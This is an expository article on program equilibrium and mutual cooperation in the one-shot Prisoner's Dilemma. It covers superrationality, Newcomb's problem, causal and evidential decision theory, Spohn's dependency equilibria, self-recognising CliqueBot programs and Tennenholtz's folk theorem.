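# Program equilibrium and mutual cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma

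## The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and the choice of a decision procedure

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, which studied game theory for its possible use in nuclear strategy. Albert Tucker named the game and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, wanted to make the idea accessible to an audience of psychologists.

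In the story that gives the Prisoner's Dilemma its name, the police hold two accomplices in separate cells, and a prosecutor makes each the same offer. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If neither confesses, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. Staying silent means cooperating with the other prisoner, and confessing means defecting.

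Program equilibrium concerns games in which each player submits a computer program to choose an act, and each program can read the other before choosing. Tennenholtz (2004) named the idea in *Program Equilibrium* and proved that two such programs can cooperate in a single play of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with neither player able to gain by submitting a different one. Howard (1988) had already described programs that do this in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, and learned as his paper went to print that R. P. McAfee had found the same thing in an unpublished 1984 article. All three changed the game to which the usual argument for defecting applies, and none found a mistake in the argument itself.

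### The payoffs and the case for defecting

Howard's paper uses the following payoffs. The first number in each cell goes to the player called Row, and the second to the player called Column.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have standard names: the temptation T = 3 for defecting on a cooperator, the reward R = 2 for mutual cooperation, the punishment P = 1 for mutual defection, and the sucker's payoff S = 0 for cooperating with a defector. Any symmetric game with T > R > P > S is a Prisoner's Dilemma. In this one, mutual cooperation also gives the largest total payoff (4, against 3 when one player defects and 2 when both do), so randomising or taking turns could not give both players more than 2.

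If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Row does better by 1 from defecting in either case, so defecting *strictly dominates* cooperating. The payoffs are symmetric, so Column should defect as well. Row can follow this reasoning without knowing Column's payoffs or having a view on whether Column is rational.

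The same conclusion follows from the concept of a *Nash equilibrium*, which is a choice for each player such that neither gains by changing only their own. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could move from 2 to 3 by defecting. If one cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator could move from 0 to 1 by defecting. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, since a player who switches to cooperating drops from 1 to 0. Randomising adds no others. If Column cooperates with probability q, Row expects 2q from cooperating and 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q from defecting, which is 1 more for every q. Howard gives a third argument, for cautious players, that defecting guarantees at least 1 while cooperating could yield 0.

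So two players who reason correctly get 1 each, when they could have gotten 2 each. Flood and Dresher seem to have taken this as evidence against the view that a game's Nash equilibria are its natural solutions.

### What "one-shot" excludes

Most familiar ways out of the dilemma work by turning it into some other game.

Cooperation can be an equilibrium in a repeated game with an uncertain number of rounds, because players can respond to a defection in a later round. A one-shot game has no later round in which to respond.

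*Reputation.* Nobody who might deal with either player afterwards finds out what they did.

*Altruism.* The payoffs already count everything a player cares about, including any concern for the other player.

The players cannot make an enforceable contract, because no court or other third party penalises a defector. A fine of 2 for defecting would lower T to 1 and P to −1, and cooperating would then dominate.

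Altruism is probably the hardest of these to keep out of one's intuitions. Howard shows that if each player valued the other's payoff as much as their own, both would get 4 from mutual cooperation, 3 if exactly one defected and 2 from mutual defection. Cooperating would then be the dominant act, so there would be no dilemma. In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, Yudkowsky complains that the story of the prisoners encourages readers to bring in altruism, because few people are wholly indifferent to an accomplice's years in jail. His replacement sets humanity against a machine that values only paperclips. Both want a substance that can cure a fatal disease or make paperclips, and the payoffs are those of the table above, in billions of lives for humanity and single paperclips for the machine. Most readers would not give up a billion lives so that the machine could have two paperclips, and a player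 in a real Prisoner's Dilemma cares just as little about the other's payoff. Both sides still do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

### When one player's act depends on how the other decides

The calculation uses the same q in both expressions, so it assumes that the chance of Column cooperating does not depend on Row's act. This assumption can fail even when the players are in separate cells and Row's act cannot affect Column. Column's act is the output of a *decision procedure*, the rule or program that determines what a player does, and Column's procedure may respond to Row's procedure or be the same procedure. Row then cannot assume that Column's act would stay the same if Row decided differently. This can happen in three ways.

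The two players may reason alike, as two good students who do the same sum get the same answer without looking at each other's work. Howard reports a 1966 argument by Anatol Rapoport that two fully rational players of the Prisoner's Dilemma are in the same position and should therefore both cooperate. The players in this case neither communicate nor observe anything about each other during play, so any link between their acts comes from what their procedures have in common.

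Howard imagines a program on a fast computer that can always work out how a slower program will play against it, and then makes the same move. The slower program therefore gets 1 if it defects and 2 if it cooperates. Defecting still dominates in the payoff table, which hasn't changed, but the two outcomes in which the players act differently can no longer occur. Mutual prediction is harder, because each prediction may have to wait for the other.

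Finally, each player may read the other's code. Tennenholtz starts from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. A program can therefore read its opponent's code and choose an act based on what it finds. The code provides more information than a forecast of the opponent's act, because it also determines what the opponent would do against any other player.

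In most real situations, players know something about each other's code but not all of it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of an AI model that others can query but not inspect, and agents that know only that they come from the same company. In its framework, each program receives a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing. If the distribution always assigns probability 1 to the actual opponent, the players are reading each other's code. If the distribution is the same whoever the opponent is, each player is in effect choosing an act in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, and the argument for defecting applies unchanged.

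Most of the formal work studies programs, largely because that case is the easiest to state exactly. Howard turned to programs to avoid what he called the "murky waters" of free will and backwards causation, where the argument about similar players tends to lead. His model does not assume that anyone is rational. Game theory ordinarily assumes that each player knows the other is rational, but Howard, following a suggestion by the game theorist K. G. Binmore, assumes that each knows the other's algorithm. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) lists more literal applications: AI agents whose source code other agents can see, smart contracts, and human institutions that work in the open.

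### The program game

Take the Prisoner's Dilemma above as the base game, with acts C and D. Let Σ be the set of programs that the players may submit. Each program in Σ takes the code of another program as input and outputs C or D. Write run(p, q) for the act that program p outputs when its input is the code of q. In the *program game*, Row submits a program p and Column submits a program q, at the same time and without consulting each other. Play then goes as follows:

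1. Row's act is run(p, q) and Column's act is run(q, p).
2. Each player receives the payoff that the table assigns to this pair of acts. Call these payoffs U₁(p, q) for Row and U₂(p, q) for Column.

A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning a pair of programs (p, q) such that neither player gains by submitting a different program. Formally, U₁(p, q) ≥ U₁(p′, q) for every program p′ in Σ, and U₂(p, q) ≥ U₂(p, q′) for every q′ in Σ. The opponent's program stays fixed in this comparison, but the opponent's act may change because the program reads the new code and can respond to it.

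The two simplest programs ignore their input. *Always-cooperate* outputs C against every program, and *always-defect* outputs D against every program. If Σ contained only these two, the program game would have the same payoff table and the same single equilibrium as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The program game can differ only if Σ also contains programs whose output depends on their input.

A program may also fail to output anything. Suppose each player submits a program that first runs the opponent's program and then copies the result. Each run sets off another and neither program ever reaches an act, so the payoffs in step 2 have no value. Tennenholtz avoids this by admitting only programs without loops, which always halt, and Howard limits the time or the number of steps. Cooper and colleagues leave the payoffs undefined when programs do not halt, and compare a program only with replacements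 that halt. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, admits every program, gives a payoff of zero to a player whose program never halts, and reduces the other payoffs slightly with each step of computation. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, mentions a rule that is perhaps the most convenient for this game, which is to count a failure to halt as a default act such as D. Then run(p, q) has a value for every pair of programs.

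Choosing a program is somewhat like entering an enforceable contract. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* discusses legal contracts and Tennenholtz's programs together, as ways of making one's conduct conditional on the other party's. A player in the program game also gives up the chance to overrule the program once it has read its opponent. But no one has to sign anything jointly, no one pays a fine, and the payoffs in the table stay the same. Tennenholtz adds that the computer running the programs need not have any authority over the players' acts, since it is only used to work out which acts the programs select.

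### Mutual defection is still an equilibrium

Suppose both players submit always-defect, so that each gets 1. If Row switches to some other program p′, Column's program still outputs D, because it ignores what it reads. Row's new program outputs either C, for a payoff of 0, or D, for a payoff of 1, so Row gains nothing. The same holds for Column, so two always-defect programs form a program equilibrium. The halting rule does not change this, since always-defect halts against everything and a replacement that did not halt would earn at most 1. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that any Nash equilibrium of the base game in which the players do not randomise is also an equilibrium of the program game when each act is replaced by the program that always performs it.

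Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium when players can read each other's code, but a player can now switch strategies without loss. In the base game, a player who switches to cooperation while the other defects loses 1, whereas in the program game, Row loses nothing by replacing always-defect with any program that defects against always-defect, including one that would cooperate with a friendlier opponent.

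Always-defect also lacks the dominance that made defecting so compelling. Against Howard's forecaster, it earns 1, while always-cooperate earns 2. Always-cooperate and the forecaster cooperate with each other, but the pair is not an equilibrium, because the forecaster's owner could earn 3 by submitting always-defect instead.

This failure shows what a cooperative equilibrium requires. Suppose two programs that do not randomise cooperate with each other, for 2 each. The only higher payoff in the table is 3, which a player gets by defecting against a program that cooperates. A player can therefore gain by switching programs only if the opponent's program would cooperate with some program that defects against it. Call a program *unexploitable* if it never does that. Mutual cooperation is then a program equilibrium exactly when both programs are unexploitable. Always-cooperate is exploitable.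 The forecaster is unexploitable, and so is always-defect, because it never cooperates. Whether cooperation can be an equilibrium therefore depends on whether two unexploitable programs can ever cooperate with each other, when each has reason not to cooperate until it has established what the other will do.

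## The argument that similar players will choose alike

Rapoport's argument for cooperating predates the first cooperating programs by almost twenty years and does not involve programs. Row knows only that Column is rational, and is supposed to work out from this that cooperating is in Row's interest. Howard calls it "clearly an unusual argument" and presents it from Row's point of view. It can be separated into the following steps.

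1. Row and Column are both rational. Each knows this about the other, knows that the other knows it, and so on.
2. They face the same problem, because the payoff table looks the same from either side.
3. Rational players who face the same problem choose the same act.
4. So either both cooperate and Row gets 2, or both defect and Row gets 1.
5. Row prefers 2 to 1 and should therefore cooperate.

Anyone who accepts step 4 will reject the dominance argument, because it holds Column's act fixed while Row's varies. On this view, Row cannot defect while Column cooperates.

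### Superrationality

Philosophers call step 3 the *mirror principle*. In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn (2007) traces it to papers by Davis (1977) and Sorensen (1985). Douglas Hofstadter popularized the same style of reasoning in 1983 under the name *superrationality*. A superrational player wants a high payoff as much as anyone does, but assumes that every other superrational player will reach the same answer to the same problem. The definition is recursive because being superrational includes taking into account that the others are superrational too.

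Hofstadter's version is more modest than Rapoport's in that it describes only superrational players, who cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else. Rapoport made a claim about rational players in general, which anyone who thinks that rational players defect will deny.

It is also more general, because the players look for the best strategy that all of them could adopt, and this strategy may involve randomising. Suppose both players independently cooperate with the same probability q. Each then expects 2q² + 3q(1 − q) + (1 − q)² = 1 + q, so the best common strategy is to cooperate for certain. If the temptation payoff T were 10 and the other payoffs stayed the same, each would expect 1 + 8q − 7q², which is highest at q = 4/7. Superrational players would then defect with probability 3/7, and each would expect about 3.3, compared with 2 from certain cooperation.

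### Testing the premises

The argument requires the players to face the same problem, and a small change to one player's payoffs can make their problems different. Suppose Column gets 10 for defecting on a cooperator while Row still gets 3. This is still the same kind of dilemma, and defecting still dominates for both players, but Column's problem now differs from Row's, so step 3 no longer applies. There is no agreed way to extend superrationality to such games.

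Identical reasoners also don't always act identically. Suppose each player in a game gets 1 if they choose different acts and nothing if they choose the same one. Two players who always matched would always get nothing, and would do better on average if each tossed a coin to decide. Identical reasoners share a decision procedure, which guarantees matching acts only if it doesn't randomise. This doesn't weaken the argument in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, because the best common strategy there doesn't involve randomising.

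The assumption that both players are rational causes more trouble. Suppose defecting were the only rational act, as the standard theory holds. Steps 1 to 3 could all still be true, since both players could be rational, face the same problem, and defect. But if Row cooperated, Row would be acting irrationally, and step 3 links only the acts of rational players. Inferring Column's cooperation from Row's therefore requires assuming that cooperating might be rational. Spohn agrees with the conclusion but finds the argument "too quick" for this reason. He thinks it needs a theory of rationality from which cooperation follows, and that it doesn't supply one.

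Binmore objects that a rational player must also cope with opponents who reason differently. How much this matters depends on how common such opponents are. Suppose that a fraction f of possible opponents are twins who always do what Row does, and that the rest cooperate with probability q whatever Row does. Row then expects 2f + 2q(1 − f) from cooperating and 1 + 2q(1 − f) from defecting. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff only if f is above 1/2, whatever the value of q. Against any opponent who isn't a twin, Row gets 1 less by cooperating than by defecting. A player who could recognise twins would avoid this loss by cooperating only with them. Howard's program does this by comparing its opponent's code with its own and cooperating only if the two are identical.

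Binmore's worry does not arise if the players are guaranteed to choose alike, but another objection remains. Technically Exists' blog post *Cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma* describes psychological twins in identical circumstances who always behave the same way and know that they do. Row's cooperation is then perfect evidence that Column cooperates, but it does not cause Column to cooperate, because neither twin can influence the other. Whatever Column does, Row gets 1 less by cooperating than by defecting. On this objection, Row should not treat Column's choice as something Row can bring about, even though the twins will choose alike.

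### Newcomb's problem

The disagreement over twins also appears in Newcomb's problem, which has only one player. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A person faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1 million or nothing. The person may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A very reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

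Dorst's *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* discusses a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is right 99% of the time. People who take one box therefore get 990,000 dollars on average, and people who take both get 11,000. The argument for taking both is that the money is already in the box or it isn't, and taking both brings 1,000 dollars more in either case. A later paper also titled *Dependency Equilibria*, by Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, cites a 2020 survey of 1,071 philosophers in which 39% accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes and 31% towards taking one.

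David Lewis argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem have the same structure. With the payoffs used here, the match is exact. Defecting always adds 1 to Row's payoff, and Column's cooperation adds 2. The 1 corresponds to the transparent box, which Row can take or leave, and the 2 to the contents of the opaque box. Row gets 3 by taking both boxes when the opaque box is full, and 0 by taking only the opaque box when it is empty.

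The two problems still seem to differ, because the opaque box in Newcomb's problem is filled according to a prediction, while Row's payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma depends on another person's act. Lewis replied that the predictor is inessential. Any process will do, whether it takes place before, during or after the choice, as long as its outcome tends to match the choice and is not affected by it. Column's reasoning is such a process if Column thinks much as Row does. Column is in the same position with respect to Row, so the dilemma is a pair of Newcomb problems side by side.

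Lewis thought that one should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and therefore that the prisoners should defect. Someone who thinks one should take only one box can use the same equivalence between the two problems to argue for cooperating.

The equivalence raises a problem for superrationality. As Technically Exists points out, a superrational player takes both boxes even when the predictor is also superrational, because deciding whether to fill a box is a different problem from deciding which boxes to take. Yet the predictor's choice matches the player's at least as reliably as a fellow prisoner's would. If the reason to cooperate with a twin is that the twin's choice will match, it should not matter whether the twin faces the same problem.

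### Causal and evidential expected utility

Two theories of rational choice give the two answers, and they differ in which probabilities they use to weight the outcomes. Write u(a, b) for Row's payoff when Row does a and Column does b. When Row's act has no effect on Column's, *causal decision theory* tells Row to maximise

U(a) = P(C) · u(a, C) + P(D) · u(a, D),

where P(C) and P(D) are the probabilities of Column's acts and stay the same whatever Row does. *Evidential decision theory* tells Row to maximise

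V(a) = P(C | a) · u(a, C) + P(D | a) · u(a, D),

where P(C | a) is the probability that Column cooperates given that Row does a. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a set of course notes, remarks that even causal decision theorists tend to accept formulas of this second kind as a measure of how desirable it is that a proposition be true. They deny that one should choose acts by it.

Under the causal formula, defecting has an expected payoff 1 higher than cooperating for every value of P(C), as in the dominance argument. Under the evidential formula, the result depends on the probability p that Column does the same as Row, whichever act Row chooses. Then V(C) = pR + (1 − p)S and V(D) = pP + (1 − p)T, where P is the punishment payoff, not a probability. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, V(C) = 2p and V(D) = 3 − 2p.

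| Probability of matching | V(C) | V(D) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |

Cooperating has the higher value when p(R − P) > (1 − p)(T − S), which rearranges to

p > (T − S) / (T − S + R − P) = 3/4.

Since T − S is larger than R − P in every Prisoner's Dilemma, the threshold is always above 1/2, and it rises as the temptation payoff T grows. In Newcomb's problem with prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, the same formula gives 0.5005, so a predictor only slightly more accurate than a coin toss is enough. A three-in-four chance that a stranger in another cell will make the same choice is a much stronger assumption.

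One act may also be stronger evidence of a matching choice than the other. In general, V(C) = 2P(C | C) and V(D) = 1 + 2P(C | D), so cooperating is better when P(C | C) exceeds P(C | D) by more than 1/2. In Binmore's mixed population, the difference between these probabilities is f, the fraction of twins, so cooperating is better when f is greater than 1/2.

Evidential reasoning can lead to losses outside the dilemma. Technically Exists describes a case called XOR blackmail, in which a homeowner has heard a rumour of termites that would cost a million dollars to deal with. A reliable predictor knows whether the termites are there. It sends a letter asking for 1,000 dollars if there are termites and it predicts that the owner won't pay, or if there are none and it predicts that the owner will, but not otherwise. Once the letter has arrived, paying is good evidence that there are no termites,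 so an evidential reasoner pays. A causal reasoner keeps the money because paying cannot remove any termites. Some more recent proposals, including functional decision theory, are designed to recommend cooperating with a twin without paying the blackmailer.

### Spohn's dependency equilibrium

Both formulas identify the best choice for one player, given that player's beliefs about the other. In an equilibrium, both players must be making their best choices at once. Wolfgang Spohn, a philosopher at the University of Konstanz, asked what an equilibrium would look like if each player maximised V. He thought of the idea in the early 1980s, put it aside as "of doubtful sense", and first published it in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (2003).

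A Nash equilibrium treats the players' acts as independent. Spohn instead starts from a joint distribution, which gives a probability to each of the four pairs of acts and allows any correlation between the two players' acts. A joint distribution is a *dependency equilibrium* if every act that a player performs with positive probability has the highest V among that player's acts, where V is calculated using the distribution's conditional probabilities.

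Robert Aumann's *correlated equilibrium* (1974) also allows correlation between the players' acts, but mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the usual story, a mediator draws a pair of acts from an agreed distribution and tells each player only their own part. A player who hears "cooperate" may revise their beliefs about the other's act, but they use the same revised beliefs to evaluate both cooperating and defecting, so defecting is still better by 1. In a dependency equilibrium, by contrast, a player who considers defecting uses the probabilities conditional on defecting.

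Those probabilities are undefined when a player never defects. For example, if the distribution gives probability 1 to mutual cooperation, P(C | D) is undefined because it is conditional on Row defecting, which has probability 0. Spohn's full definition therefore uses a sequence of distributions that approach the original one and give every pair of acts positive probability. The original distribution qualifies if, for at least one such sequence, every act to which it gives positive probability has a limiting V at least as high as that of any alternative.

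Mutual cooperation passes this test. Take a small number ε, give mutual defection probability ε, give each of the two mismatched pairs probability ε², and give mutual cooperation the rest. As ε shrinks to zero, the distribution approaches certain mutual cooperation. Then

- V(C) = 2(1 − ε − 2ε²) / (1 − ε − ε²), which approaches 2;
- V(D) = (ε + 3ε²) / (ε + ε²) = (1 + 3ε) / (1 + ε), which approaches 1.

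Cooperating is the only act with positive probability in the limit, and it has the higher value. The same holds for Column by symmetry, so (C, C) is a dependency equilibrium.

For mutual defection, let each player cooperate independently with probability ε. Then V(D) = 1 + 2ε approaches 1 and V(C) = 2ε approaches 0, so (D, D) also qualifies. The two mismatched outcomes do not qualify, because a player who cooperates while the other is certain to defect gets 0, and V(D) is never below 1.

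The choice of sequence matters a great deal. If the players' probabilities of defecting were independent, V(D) would approach 3 near mutual cooperation, and (C, C) would fail. Cooperation depends on the belief that if one player were to defect, the other would probably be defecting too. A probability of one half is enough to keep V(D) at or below 2. But the definition requires only that some sequence works, not that anyone has reason to hold the beliefs it represents.

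Other dependency equilibria lie between the two pure ones. In one family, each player cooperates with probability x, for any x from 0 to 1. The probability that the other player cooperates is (1 + x)/2 given that the first cooperates, and x/2 given that the first defects. Because these probabilities differ by 1/2, cooperating and defecting have the same expected payoff, 1 + x. At x = 1/2, the players choose the same act with probability 3/4, which is the threshold found above.

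In another family of dependency equilibria, the players expect different payoffs, although the game is symmetric. In the most unequal of these, three outcomes have probability 1/3 each: both cooperate, both defect, or Row defects while Column cooperates. Row expects 2 and Column expects 1, whichever act each chooses. The inequality cannot be greater, because Spohn and colleagues prove that no player in a dependency equilibrium expects less than they could guarantee by themselves, which here is 1.

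They also prove that any outcome every player likes at least as well as a given dependency equilibrium is itself a dependency equilibrium. Players who each pursue their own payoff can therefore reach mutual cooperation, and the proof doesn't require symmetry. This answers two of the complaints about the mirror principle. But (D, D) is also a dependency equilibrium, so the concept permits cooperation without selecting it. Spohn and colleagues note that this would be resolved by a further rule that players choose an equilibrium that no other improves on for one player without harming another. They do not defend such a rule.

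Without it, dependency equilibrium allows some strange results. Suppose two people get 2 each for meeting at one place, 1 each for meeting at another, and nothing for missing each other. In one dependency equilibrium, each is sure that the other will go to whichever place they don't, and both get nothing. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) gives a geometric reason to expect many equilibria. A typical game has only isolated Nash equilibria, while the equations for dependency equilibria usually have a high-dimensional set of solutions.

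The idea has attracted interest outside philosophy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which proposes a framework for multi-agent learning, bases its equilibrium concept on Spohn's. *Entangled Equilibria and the Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, a forum post, generalises Nash equilibrium along similar lines, and its author asked readers whether the concept already existed.

### A causal explanation of the correlation

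Spohn and colleagues argue that the players' acts can be correlated without influencing each other, because they may have a common cause. The prisoners of the original story, for example, could have committed crimes together for years and formed their expectations of each other well before the police separated them. This is a reply to the objection that, if the acts cannot affect each other, a correlation between them seems to require a causal loop in which each act depends on the other. Economists who study people's tendency to expect others to choose as they do sometimes call it magical thinking.

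Similar players' choices may be correlated, but that doesn't show that a player should act on the correlation, and for most of his career Spohn thought that one shouldn't. He writes in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012) that he had been an "ardent two-boxer" since 1976. Two-boxers are taunted for ending up poor, and they usually reply that they can't help it if someone rewards irrationality. Spohn came to find this reply self-pitying, and he now argues that a causal decision theorist should take one box.

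His argument depends on separating a decision from the act that carries it out, and he develops it using Gregory Kavka's *toxin puzzle*. A scientist offers a person 10,000 dollars if, at midnight, they intend to drink a toxin the following noon. The toxin causes a few hours of sickness and no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks for the intention, and the money depends only on its reading. By noon the person has nothing left to gain from drinking, and someone who foresees this seems unable to form the intention.

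Spohn treats the decision as an event with two effects, the scanner's reading at midnight and the drinking at noon. Deciding to drink leads to both the money and the sickness, and neither follows otherwise. Since the money is worth far more than a few healthy hours, the rational decision is to drink. A person who has really decided, in Spohn's sense, does not reconsider at noon.

Newcomb's problem has the same structure on this account. The decision to take one box causes both the act of taking it and the prediction, because the predictor detects the decision. Spohn uses the term *reflexive* decision model for a model that includes the agent's decisions among the causes. If the causal diagram leaves out the decision, an arrow appears to run backwards from the act to the earlier prediction. Spohn calls this a "shadow arrow", which results from omitting the common cause.

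Ellery Eells had included decisions in his causal diagram in 1982 and reached the opposite conclusion. In the diagram, an unknown factor influences both the prediction and the agent's decision. An agent who knows their own beliefs and desires already has whatever evidence the act would provide about that factor. For this agent, the act and the prediction are no longer correlated, so taking both boxes is better.

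Spohn accepts this reasoning for Eells's diagram and illustrates the difference with smoking. If a gene caused both the desire to smoke and lung cancer, and smoking were harmless, a person with the desire would gain nothing by abstaining. If instead the desire caused cancer by some route other than smoking, a rational person would have reason not to have the desire, and so would not smoke. Spohn still counts himself a causal decision theorist because he advises people to act on a correlation only where the decision itself is the common cause.

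### Objections to the reflexive account

The most obvious difficulty is timing. In Newcomb's problem, the agent may hear about the boxes only after the predictor has filled them, which seems too late for a decision to influence the prediction. Spohn answers that a rational agent may have been committed to taking one box all along without considering the question, much as most people have long believed that no polar bears live in Africa without thinking about it. He admits that this "may be the weak part" of his account.

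It is also unclear why a player would stick to the decision. Suppose Row has decided to cooperate and this has already affected Column. Row can still get 1 more by defecting. Spohn rules this out by defining being decided to include refusing to reconsider, so the conclusion holds only for players who can bind themselves in this way. In his 2007 paper he says that the players are free to break the connection between them, "in which case they defect". A critic could fairly ask why they would maintain it.

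The account fits the Prisoner's Dilemma less well than the toxin puzzle, where the scanner reads the decision directly. Row's decision can be a common cause of both acts only if it influences Column's decision. That is plausible for old accomplices who have spent years learning what to expect from each other, but Rapoport's players may be strangers who resemble each other only because both are rational. If their decisions are linked, the link is an earlier cause that shaped both, such as a similar education. Eells's diagram shows this structure, and in it a player who knows their own mind should defect.

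*Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also recommends taking one box, but argues for it differently. It adds non-causal knowledge to an ordinary causal model, an approach it claims is more intuitive than Spohn's reflexive diagrams.

In their joint paper, Spohn and colleagues evaluate whole states of mind rather than acts. They assign each player a range of possible *mental set-ups*, meaning the beliefs and desires from which an act follows, and a joint distribution over the set-ups of all players. A player has reason to be discontent if one of their set-ups has positive probability but a lower conditional expected utility than another. In equilibrium, no player has reason to be discontent. This standard judges which set-up is good to have, but someone who already has one may be unable to exchange it. Players in the program game can choose their set-up, and the opponent's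 act can depend on that choice without any common cause.

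## Programs that cooperate only with an exact copy, and the outcomes programs can sustain

A program can make its action depend on the opponent's program just by comparing the opponent's code with its own. *CliqueBot* cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz arrived at this program independently, McAfee in the unpublished *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions* (1984). CliqueBot is unexploitable because it cooperates only with copies of itself, which cooperate back. So two unexploitable programs can cooperate with each other.

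### Why two copies are in equilibrium

Suppose that both players submit CliqueBot.

1. Each program finds that the opponent's code matches its own and outputs C, so each player gets 2.
2. If Row submits any other program p′, Column's CliqueBot finds a difference between the texts and outputs D.
3. Row then gets 1 if p′ defects, 0 if p′ cooperates, and something in between if p′ randomises.
4. Row therefore loses at least 1 by switching. The same holds for Column, so the two copies form a program equilibrium.

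Because CliqueBot is unexploitable, no deviator can get a payoff of 3. At best, a deviator can turn mutual cooperation into mutual defection. This is the basic pattern of a cooperative program equilibrium.

The proof does not depend on how p′ works. CliqueBot never runs the opponent's program or predicts its act. It compares two finite texts, which takes a finite number of steps, so it always halts.

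Column's program reads the text that Row submits, so the objection to the twin argument, that Row's act cannot influence Column's, does not apply here. Submitting anything other than an exact copy of CliqueBot causes Column to defect, so causal and evidential decision theory agree about which program to submit against CliqueBot.

This equilibrium is also stricter than the one in which both players submit always-defect. A player who switches to any other program lowers their payoff by at least 1, even if that program would have cooperated, whereas a player in the always-defect equilibrium could switch to many other programs without losing anything.

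### How a program can refer to its own code

In the program game, each program receives only the opponent's code, so CliqueBot needs another way to get its own. It cannot contain a full copy of itself, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end.

Tennenholtz avoids the problem by having the computer give each program both texts, under the names P1 and P2. His program cooperates if P1 = P2 and defects otherwise. Howard wrote a BASIC program that recognises itself. *Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2013) describes it as printing "Same Program" when its input is its own text and "Different Program" otherwise.

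Programmers call the general technique *quining*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. In *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, Peters and Szentes (2009) carry it out with a *Gödel coding*, which assigns a different whole number to every text. Some texts have one blank where a number can be written. If text number k is one of these, fill(k) is the number of the text that results from writing k in its blank. The construction has four steps.

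1. Write the template "Cooperate if the opponent's number is fill( ); otherwise defect", with a blank between the brackets.
2. The template is itself a text, so it has a number. Call it t.
3. Write t in the blank. The result is a complete program: "Cooperate if the opponent's number is fill(t); otherwise defect."
4. Work out fill(t). By definition, it is the number of the text that results from writing t in the blank of the template. That text is the program in step 3.

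The program contains the template's number and instructions for calculating its own number from that one. It cooperates with an opponent exactly when the opponent's number is the same as its own.

In general, a program can't include its own number directly, because no n is the number of the program "Cooperate if the opponent's number is n; otherwise defect". Changing n changes the program's text, and therefore its number. The template avoids this problem because its number is fixed before anyone fills in the blank.

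### The folk theorem for program games

The same comparison of texts can support many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. To describe them, we let programs randomise. Each program outputs a probability of cooperating, and the computer draws the two acts independently. A program can read its opponent's code but not the result of its opponent's draw.

Row's *minimax value* is the lowest payoff to which Column can hold Row, if Row responds as well as possible to whatever Column does. Formally,

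v₁ = min over σ₂ of max over s₁ of u₁(s₁, σ₂),

where s₁ ranges over Row's acts and σ₂ over Column's probability distributions on acts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if Column cooperates with probability y, Row's best response is to defect, which yields 1 + 2y. Column makes this as low as possible by choosing y = 0, so v₁ = 1. By symmetry, v₂ = 1.

A pair of payoffs is *feasible* if the players can get it in expectation by randomising independently, and *individually rational* if it gives each player at least their minimax value. Tennenholtz proved that the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly those that are both feasible and individually rational. Game theorists call such results *folk theorems*, after a result about repeated games that many of them knew before anyone published it. Ariel Rubinstein's book *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998) had already covered this setting and included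 a folk theorem for it.

The first half of the proof constructs a program for any such pair of payoffs. Choose acts, or probabilities of acts, that produce the target payoffs, and have both players submit one text with the following instructions:

- If the opponent's text differs from this one, play whatever holds the opponent to their minimax value.
- Otherwise, play Row's part of the target if this program is playing for Row, and Column's part if it is playing for Column.

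Each program receives as input which player it is acting for, so identical texts can produce different actions. If both players submit this text, both get their target payoffs. A player who submits anything else gets at most their minimax value, which is no higher than the target, so neither gains by switching.

The second half shows that no program equilibrium gives a player less than the minimax value. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, each player in a two-player game can randomise in a way that guarantees this value whatever the other does. A program can do the same by ignoring its input and randomising in that way. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, always defecting guarantees 1, so a player who expected less would switch to a program that always defects.

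The punishment doesn't need a later round, as it would in a repeated game, because a program reads the opponent's text before it acts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the punishment is to defect, which is also the best response to a defector. In other games, punishing may also hurt the punisher, but a program committed to it carries it out anyway. Tennenholtz proves his theorem for any number of players. With three or more, each program checks the others' texts and, if one differs, helps hold that player to the minimax value.

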